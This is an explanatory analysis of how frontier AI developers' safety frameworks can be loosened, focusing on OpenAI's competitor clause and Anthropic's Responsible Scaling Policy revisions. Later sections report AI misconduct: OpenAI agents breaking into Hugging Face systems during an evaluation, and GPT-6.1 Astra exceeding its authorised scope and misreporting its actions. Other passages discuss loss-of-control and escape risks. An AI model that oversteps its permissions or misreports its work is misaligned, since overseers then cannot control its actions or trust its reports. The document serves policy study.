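# National-security and competitor clauses in frontier AI developers' safety policies

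## Safety frameworks, usage policies and how each can be loosened

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. They wrote most of their own rules on how safe a model must be before release and what customers may do with it. They can relax those rules, and some have announced in advance when they might, for instance if a rival releases a similar model with weaker protections. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now buy these models, so the terms on which a company may relax its rules matter to governments as well as to ordinary users.

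A safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its own models. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and the developer enforces it by contract and sometimes by technical controls.

A safety framework is built from if-then rules. The developer picks a dangerous ability, sets the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary, called a capability threshold, and tests new models against it. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, limiting access, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could run without the company's controls).

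OpenAI and Anthropic both tie their safeguards against biological weapons to what a model can do, regardless of who the customer is. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold when it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could have done using the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. The higher "Critical" threshold applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could run the whole engineering cycle with no person involved. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold similar to High, for models that can significantly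 help people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The protections it lists include classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

A ban on military use, by contrast, depends on the customer and the purpose, so it belongs in a usage policy. If a developer forbids armed forces to use its model, an army can't use it even to sort maintenance records, however far the model falls below every capability threshold. A hospital using a much more dangerous model would not breach the ban. Anthropic likewise keeps its framework for catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on social effects. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, also put the industry's turn to military work under current harms. OpenAI, Google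 and Meta lifted their bans on military use in 2024 and 2025 without needing to change a safety framework.

Safety frameworks and usage policies overlap in places. Anthropic's recommended measures at the biological threshold include detecting and acting on usage policy violations, and OpenAI lists banning customers who break its usage policies as a possible safeguard. A company that rewrites its usage policy can therefore weaken a safeguard that its framework relies on.

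### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first one on 19 September that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a version labelled a beta, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

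On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The text, archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. A company may continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below those thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve this, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

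That promise makes no exception for rivals' actions or national security, but other parts of the text weaken it. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may define them by deployment context as well as by what the model can do. A company could therefore set one threshold for public use and another for a closed government network without breaking its commitment. Companies may also change their approach over time if they publish the change and their reasons. The commitments are voluntary, and the text names no body to enforce them.

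Only some of the frameworks fully include the promise to stop. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. METR's count used a version of Anthropic's framework that the company has since replaced.

### Four ways to loosen a safeguard

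A competitor clause makes a developer's safeguards depend on what rival developers do. In the plainest example, OpenAI may, on certain conditions, lower its safeguards if another company releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. The reasoning behind such clauses depends on the baseline used to measure risk. A developer can measure its model's risk against a fixed historical standard, or it can measure marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to a world in which a rival's model is already available. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong, describes a problem with each approach. A fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while careless ones carry on. Measuring marginal risk can lead to "risk creep", in which each developer adds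 little to the existing risk but the total keeps rising. For example, one company might release a model with weak protections, a second might relax its own to a level slightly better than that, and a third might then measure itself against both.

A national-security exemption lifts a restriction for defence or intelligence work, and can appear in a policy, a contract or a law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Unlike a competitor clause, a national-security exemption requires no outside event to take effect, because the identity of the user is enough.

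Developers already make exceptions for trusted customers as part of normal practice. Anthropic provides for "trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" at its biological threshold, so a vetted vaccine laboratory, for example, could get answers that the classifiers would block for everyone else. When it planned these arrangements in 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would judge partners on their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their purpose was. OpenAI's written policy leaves more room. An illustrative appendix gives three arguments that malicious users cannot do severe harm with a model: they cannot get dangerous help from it, monitors will stop them in time, or the people with access will not misuse it. OpenAI requires only "one or more" of these for each route to harm, so trust in the customer can be enough on its own.

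A company can also loosen its framework through ordinary revision of the text. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and July 2026. The most important example is the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic had earlier committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, and the new version made the company's plans partly dependent on what other developers do. Changing the text takes few steps. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it need not give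 advance notice. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra shows that a developer can be revising its safety rules just as they are about to apply. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The same day, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. These events do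 not prove that OpenAI was weakening the framework. The 2025 version already said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical threshold, and the company announced stronger safeguards for Astra. But the 2025 version also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the people who had to apply that rule could also change it.

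Some of the four routes are much more visible to outsiders than others. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any use of its competitor clause, and Anthropic logs each revision in a changelog, but an exception for a trusted customer may leave no public trace. Anthropic expects to redact its public risk reports, partly to protect details about the organisations it works with.

A company can also loosen a safeguard without taking any of these routes, by interpreting its own commitments permissively. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it did what it promised. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median.

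### Express national-security exceptions

Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026 version) contains an express clause letting the company set its safeguards aside for national security. These two developers' policies have drawn most of the debate.

The evidence is weaker for the other ten companies in METR's comparison. METR identified nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks, from capability thresholds to procedures for updating the text. A national-security exception is not among them, so most frameworks are unlikely to have one, but a list of common elements could miss a clause that only one or two companies had adopted. The count of zero such exceptions also excludes OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document published in May 2026 to align the company's practices with new laws. OpenAI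 (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

Both texts mention national security, but in provisions that do not lower any safeguard. Anthropic may redact parts of a public risk report to comply with national-security restrictions, and its outside reviewers must keep such matters confidential. OpenAI plans to consult the US government about nuclear risks because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

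Unless a framework makes an exception, a sale to a defence ministry counts as a deployment like any other. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, and again when the conditions of a deployment change significantly, for example when a customer gets the weights or permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on the customer's own data). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to review major contracts for consistency with the company's policy, and these would presumably include a large military contract.

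This binds a military customer less than it might seem to, because the thresholds are mostly about other people. OpenAI's High biological threshold concerns terrorism by non-state actors, and Anthropic's equivalent concerns individuals and groups with basic technical training. Neither company had in mind a government laboratory with its own specialists, and a defence ministry that passed the vetting could receive a model with fewer restrictions as a trusted customer, without anyone invoking national security. At its threshold for automated research, however, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That recommendation is to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it unilaterally.

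## OpenAI's clause on rivals with weaker safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no express exception for national security, but since April 2025 it has had one for competition. The original version of December 2023 had no such exception, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues noted in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. At the time, OpenAI would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025).

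The 2025 revision dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had no operational role. It kept the High and Critical levels, defined them more clearly, and added section 4.3, "Marginal risk". Fortune reported that some safety experts praised the clearer risk categories while others were worried. The Decoder pointed out that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4.

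### Section 4.3 step by step

Under section 4.3, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this raises the baseline risk in the world, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. For example, if a rival published the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, anyone could download the model and train away its refusals. OpenAI could then argue that the classifiers on its own model, which also hinder legitimate biologists, protect hardly anyone.

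The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but under the framework itself the rival only has to develop one. An unreleased model adds little to the baseline risk unless someone steals it or its owner misuses it, so OpenAI would struggle to justify loosening its safeguards in response, though the wording doesn't rule it out. The rival's system also only has to reach a capability threshold, so OpenAI could have a model far beyond the High threshold and point to a rival that has barely crossed it. Because the trigger covers Critical capability too, OpenAI could use the clause to adopt weaker protections on its most dangerous models.

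The clause is otherwise narrow. OpenAI may adjust safeguards only in the capability area where the rival fell short, so a competitor's lax biological safeguards do not justify loosening OpenAI's safeguards against hacking. A rival's release can affect how much protection OpenAI's model needs, but not whether the model counts as High in biology, because OpenAI measures that against the tools available in 2021.

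OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the scenario has occurred before it adjusts anything. The framework gives no method for confirming this, no standard of evidence and no role for an outside checker. During a war, it might be impossible to inspect a Chinese rival's models.

OpenAI must then satisfy every condition in the clause. The most important is that OpenAI must assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI alone judges whether it has met this condition. It does not quantify "meaningfully," but it does quantify "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A rise in attacks that each killed ten people would therefore not count unless their combined harm was much larger.

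OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment, but the clause does not require it to give advance notice, name the rival or list the safeguards it has relaxed.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to validate that claim. The stated purpose is to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI did not specify how much more protective its safeguards must be or who should receive the information.

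The clause has no end date either. If the rival later repaired its safeguards, OpenAI would have no express duty to restore its own. The framework also leaves unclear whether "safeguards" in section 4.3 includes the security controls that protect a model's weights from theft, because it lists those controls separately in some places and counts them as safeguards in others. This matters because a thief who copied the weights could remove most of the other protections.

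### The baseline factor in section 4.2

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking section 4.3. Before it deploys a High model, its Safety Advisory Group must judge whether the planned safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under section 4.2, the group weighs the model's capability, its associated risks, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. To estimate the baseline, the group reviews outside models that have crossed the capability thresholds, along with "any public evidence" of how their developers protect them.

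Section 4.3 lowers the standard that OpenAI's safeguards have to meet, while section 4.2 keeps the standard but may allow safeguards that would fall short if the rivals' models didn't exist. For example, the group might normally want both classifiers and identity checks before approving a model at the High biological threshold. If two rivals already offered similar models with neither, the group could conclude that classifiers alone were enough. OpenAI would not have adjusted its requirements, so it would have no adjustment to acknowledge. Public evidence about the rivals would be enough, without rigorous confirmation, and OpenAI would not have to show that it was still more protective than they were.

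The Safety Advisory Group must still conclude that the remaining risk is low enough, and the baseline is only one of the things it considers. The baseline could even count in favor of stronger safeguards, since a weakly protected model adds more risk when every rival has protected its own well. For major deployments OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning, so readers might learn that rivals' models had changed the decision, unless OpenAI redacted that part. Still, section 4.2 probably deserves more scrutiny than it has had, because the group applies it whenever it reviews a model's safeguards, whereas section 4.3 may never be used.

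### Who recommends, decides and oversees

Section 4.3 does not assign the decision to anyone, so the framework's general rules apply. The process is the same as for changes to the framework's text. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The decision-maker can accept any remaining risk, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

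The group has less power than its name suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say on the group's decisions. Leadership can also act without the group, and OpenAI wrote in the framework that the group cannot "filibuster".

The chief executive, who probably feels the pressure of competition more than anyone else at the company, therefore decides whether a competitor's conduct justifies weaker safeguards. No regulator or outside expert has to agree. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information, and can report suspected violations under an internal policy. The board therefore has some chance of learning about a badly reasoned adjustment.

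### Whether OpenAI has changed or used the clause

The April 2025 text appears to still be in force. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, but its post did not mention the competitor clause. Its 1 September assessment of Astra used the 2025 definition of Critical cybersecurity capability. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for documenting the safety of training runs. The newest posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page in early November included no new Preparedness Framework, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is an overview of the company's safeguards.

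Astra reached the Critical level, and OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, apparently before finishing the update it had expected to make first.

There is no sign that OpenAI has invoked section 4.3. To do so, it would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and it has instead justified its 2026 releases by its own safeguards. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated three new models as High in both cybersecurity and biology and presented a tailored set of safeguards as sufficient. Its case for releasing Astra also rested on its own protections. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, again listed stronger safeguards and did not cite rivals' conduct.

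This is good evidence about section 4.3 but weak evidence about section 4.2, because the Safety Advisory Group can weigh rivals' deployments without anyone announcing it.

### Does matching a weaker rival add little risk?

The argument behind the clause has some force. Safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, and they provide little protection if an attacker can quickly get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, and it warned Astra's users that safety checks might slow or stop legitimate security work. In cybersecurity, defenders with a heavily restricted model could also lose ground to attackers with an unrestricted one. However, OpenAI can address that problem by giving vetted defenders more access without loosening the model for everyone else, as it plans to do for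 Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Whether matching a rival's weaker safeguards is harmless depends largely on what attackers do after a model turns them away. Suppose 1,000 people want to use an AI model for an attack. Of these, 600 start with a careful developer's model and 400 with a rival's model, which stops 50% of the people who try it. Each person the careful developer blocks has a 30% chance of trying the rival's model next.

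If the careful developer stops 95% of its 600 attackers, 30 get through. Of the 570 it blocks, 171 try the rival and about 86 succeed. Another 200 attackers who started with the rival get through, so the total is about 316.

Now suppose the developer lowers its safeguards and stops only 60%. Then 240 get through directly. It blocks the other 360, of whom 108 try the rival and 54 succeed there. With the rival's own 200, the total is 494. The number of successful attackers has risen by 57%, even though the developer has kept its promise to remain more protective and still stops a larger share than its rival does.

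In general, let N be the number of attackers who start with the careful developer, s the share it stops, r the share the rival stops, and w the share of blocked attackers who try the rival. Then N × [(1 − s) + s × w × (1 − r)] of them eventually succeed with one developer or the other. Each percentage point by which the careful developer lowers s adds N × [1 − w × (1 − r)] / 100 successful attackers, or 5.1 in the example. Lowering s adds none only if w is 1 and r is 0, meaning that every blocked attacker switches and the rival stops nobody, so all 1,000 succeed whatever the careful developer does.

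The table keeps the split of 600 and 400 but varies the other two assumptions.

| Blocked attackers who try the rival | Attackers the rival stops | Successes if the developer stops 95% | Successes if it stops 60% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 316 | 494 | 57% |
| 100% | 50% | 515 | 620 | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 601 | 748 | 24% |
| 90% | 5% | 897 | 928 | 3% |
| 100% | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

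OpenAI's argument is strong when the rival has almost no protections and nearly everyone knows about it and can use it, but weak in the other cases. The example also leaves out people who fail with the rival and then turn to the careful developer. If 30% of the rival's 200 blocked attackers did so, the totals would be about 319 and 518, an increase of 63%.

Williams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without numbers. They argue that when a company lowers its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival, misuse risk would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two models together.

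The brief rates awareness and easy switching as questionable. Some attackers may use the best-known model even if a less famous one would help them more. Switching from a commercial service to a model with published weights can also be awkward, because the user may need suitable hardware and some skill to run it. This weakens the case that best supports OpenAI's argument. A model with published weights may block nobody, but an attacker blocked elsewhere won't necessarily get it working. The third row of the table comes closest to that situation and shows an increase of 24%.

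According to the brief, attackers would probably gain something by combining models. Two models with different strengths could help an attacker more than either could alone. The table doesn't account for this, so its figures are probably too low if the models complement each other. The assumption of equal capability is also generous. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. If that claim was right, an attacker whom Astra turned away at the time would have had to use a less capable model.

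### What OpenAI would have to verify

The example uses known numbers, but a real company would have to estimate them, mostly from outside the rival company. Williams and colleagues break the task into three steps: establishing that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are not equivalent, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

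Companies find it hard to tell which capability thresholds even their own models meet. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having settled whether the model needed them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. It did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, even though it had full access to the model and experts testing it against a hardened browser and operating system. A company studying a rival's model would have less evidence, and the rival's publicity might exaggerate what the model can do.

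Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and testing a model shows only part of what protects it. OpenAI, for example, combines refusals trained into the model, classifiers around the model, and later detection of suspicious accounts. A competitor that measured only GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals would have arrived at something like the 59% figure. If it had then matched that figure, its safeguards would have been well below OpenAI's actual level of protection.

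The last step requires a definition of a "meaningful" increase, which OpenAI's framework does not give. The company would also need to know how attackers behave, including the switching rate that the example depends on, and nobody has good data on that.

A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates its safeguards becomes more likely to loosen its own, so these errors do not cancel out. Commercial pressure also encourages loosening, and companies may overrate their own protections. Williams and colleagues note that developers have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, which could make the comparison more reliable. OpenAI could have made such joint testing a condition of the clause, but the phrase "rigorously confirm" lets the company choose the method.

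### Why loss-of-control risks add up

The marginal-risk argument assumes that one company's model can substitute for another's. This is at least partly true of misuse, since a terrorist who fails with one model may succeed with another. It is not true of loss of control, where a model does harm by acting outside its developer's authority. Preventing one company's model from escaping does not make a competitor's model more likely to escape.

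Williams and colleagues give the example of a poorly protected model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. Adding a second such model could double the probability. If the failures are independent, the probability is 1.99% for two models and about 9.6% for ten. Independence is a simplification. The combined probability would be lower if the models shared a flaw and tended to fail in the same circumstances. If several escaped and exchanged code or strategies, as the brief suggests they might, the total harm could be much higher.

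In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in would have been just as likely whatever safeguards OpenAI's rivals had.

The competitor clause in section 4.3 also covers safeguards against a misaligned model. At the High threshold for cybersecurity, the framework requires such safeguards before large-scale use inside the company. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area" and does not distinguish protections against criminals from protections against the model itself. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent OpenAI from loosening protections against the model, but OpenAI could easily have limited the clause to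 misuse, where the argument for it makes some sense.

### How standards could erode, and OpenAI's answer

Williams and colleagues argue that comparing oneself with competitors could erode safety standards in two ways, even if every company measured perfectly. The first is a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer in effect sets the industry's standard. A single defector could lead several companies to lower their safeguards at about the same time. The second is a "boiling frog" process, in which small increases in risk add up, much like the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum has described. Ten successive adjustments that each raised overall risk by 3% would together raise it by about 34%.

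The brief contrasts this with aviation, where it is hard to imagine a company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had killed more people. In biosecurity, people do sometimes accept that one more laboratory working with a virus adds relatively little risk if several already do. Unlike frontier developers, however, those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight.

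OpenAI's answer to the concern about a race to the bottom is already in the conditions of section 4.3. The company must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and because it must also avoid meaningfully increasing risk, it should not loosen anything important. It must publicly acknowledge any adjustment, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

The reply is only partial. Suppose the defector stops 50% of attackers and five competitors each stop 95%. All five could drop to 55% and still be more protective than the defector, though most of their extra protection would be gone. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and each company would judge for itself whether it had met that condition. The conditions do even less to prevent gradual erosion, because OpenAI has to assess each new adjustment but has no fixed baseline for adding up earlier ones, whether its own or other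 companies'. Public acknowledgement would help a regulator track the adjustments, if one took on the job, but competitors would also learn of another rival with weaker safeguards that they could cite.

Fear of lawsuits could do more than the clause to stop companies from weakening their safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that a company which recognises a risk, protects against it and then weakens the protection because of a rival would have trouble arguing in court that the harm was unforeseeable. In some jurisdictions, the defence that the attacker could have used someone else's model might also fail. They compare this to asbestos cases, in which some courts have held every negligent employer liable even though exposure at the other workplaces would have been enough to make the worker ill.

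### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Competition does not always lead OpenAI to loosen its standards. In late September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did badly in internal safety tests.

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the new version to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI had intended it to power ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), citing comments by OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reports that the model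 did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported its own actions. A model that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did is especially hard to supervise when it works alone for long periods.

OpenAI had already accepted delays that summer. On 7 August it said it would slow work on the original Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it was preparing for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI then released Astra but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. These decisions suggest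 that a company in a race won't always take the first excuse to go faster.

However, the cancellation bears only indirectly on section 4.3. The failed tests concerned the model's own conduct, the area where a rival's weaker safeguards least justify loosening OpenAI's own. The reports did not suggest that a competitor had released a comparable model with poor safeguards, so OpenAI cancelled the release when the clause gave it no excuse to go ahead. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it gave up less by cancelling than it would have by withholding its only flagship.

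OpenAI also had a business reason for caution. An AI agent that exceeds its permissions and lies about it is a bad product, and it harms the customers who use it. Safeguards against biological weapons, by contrast, inconvenience customers and mostly benefit people who have never used the model. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will withhold a model it can't trust, but weaker evidence that it would keep strict misuse safeguards while a rival was winning customers by dropping them.

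Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for scrapping the model but objected that a private company should not make that decision. The same objection applies to the competitor clause. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive can withhold a model that the Safety Advisory Group would have approved, or release one that the group advised against, unless the board steps in.

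## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its rules about competitors

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), had a rule about competitors before OpenAI's did. Since its first version, in September 2023, the RSP has let Anthropic adjust its safeguards because of what other AI developers do. The rule was originally meant for unlikely emergencies but is now central to the policy. OpenAI promises certain safeguards and may lower them if a rival is careless, while Anthropic promises a smaller set regardless of its rivals and commits to more only if they are careful or far behind.

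### From emergency clause to competitor clause

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which grew stricter as models grew more dangerous. Under the policy, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic built models faster than it could protect them. PC Gamer quoted that wording when Anthropic dropped the commitment.

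Anthropic allowed itself one exception, for an "extreme emergency". It could loosen the restrictions substantially if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would have to consult government authorities, but would not need their approval, and would make its case in public as far as it could. An ordinary competitor with sloppy safeguards would not have justified the exception. No other version of the policy has come so close to a national-security exemption.

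The October 2024 rewrite set a much lower bar for lowering safeguards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the wording. Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic justified this with the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI adopted six months later. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause does not require lobbying, but it does promise to stay more protective than the other developer, which Anthropic did not.

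### Version 2.2 and the security standard

Anthropic has also loosened the policy without citing competitors. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months in the new version of the policy, reasoning that rushing makes tests worse. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

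A more telling change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. ASL-3 includes a security standard, which determines which kinds of thief the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. The standard had previously expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a foreign government's control. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. The standard therefore no longer required protection against a skilled employee acting alone, or against any employee, skilled or not, whom a foreign intelligence service had blackmailed.

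Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The biological threats behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats a model's refusals) is more likely than theft to cause that. Anthropic also said that few employees could steal the weights. The threats from automated AI research mostly involve sabotage by the AI system itself, and theft plays little part in them.

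This reasoning is fairly sound, except where a thief publishes the weights, because many people would then have an unguarded model. The company described the change as a minor revision to a footnote. The timing raises the question of whether the company could have met the older standard on 22 May, which it did not say.

### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the company's commitment to pause regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which one party's restraint achieves little unless the others show it too.

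Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the company's argument that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. The premise is that the level of catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. If one pauses to build better safeguards while the others carry on with weak ones, the risk from the others remains, and the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The one that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", but that it looked likely enough to prepare for.

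Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same case to *TIME* more bluntly. He argued that stopping would not have helped anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the new version, thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had long reserved the right to retreat if other developers did not adopt similar commitments, though he accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment. The October 2024 wording supports his point about the right to retreat, as Anthropic's pause was never unconditional.

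On this argument, a pause by Anthropic makes the world safer only if the risk from its own models is larger than the amount by which everyone else's risk would rise if Anthropic fell behind and lost its influence. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and everyone else's together carry 10%, and simply add the two to get 11%. Anthropic should pause if that would raise the others' risk to 10.5%, because the total would fall to 10.5%, but it should carry on if a pause would raise the others' risk to 12%.

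Nobody has measured *d*, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that it is large. Some of the company's own statements suggest that it might be small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If so, a developer that stopped training new models could still do valuable safety research for some time on the ones it had. Amodei also describes a "race to the top", in which responsible practices at one company spread to others because recruits and customers ask for them, and a pause might be one of those practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) answers that the effect is strongest when the company setting the example is in the lead, and a company that pauses alone gives up the lead.

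Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause shortly before it might have had to decide whether to keep it. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, the company had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the main risks of misalignment. The timing does not prove motive, and the new policy requires regular reports on these risks.

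### Company plans beside industry-wide recommendations

Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has a table of four capability thresholds. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever other companies do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

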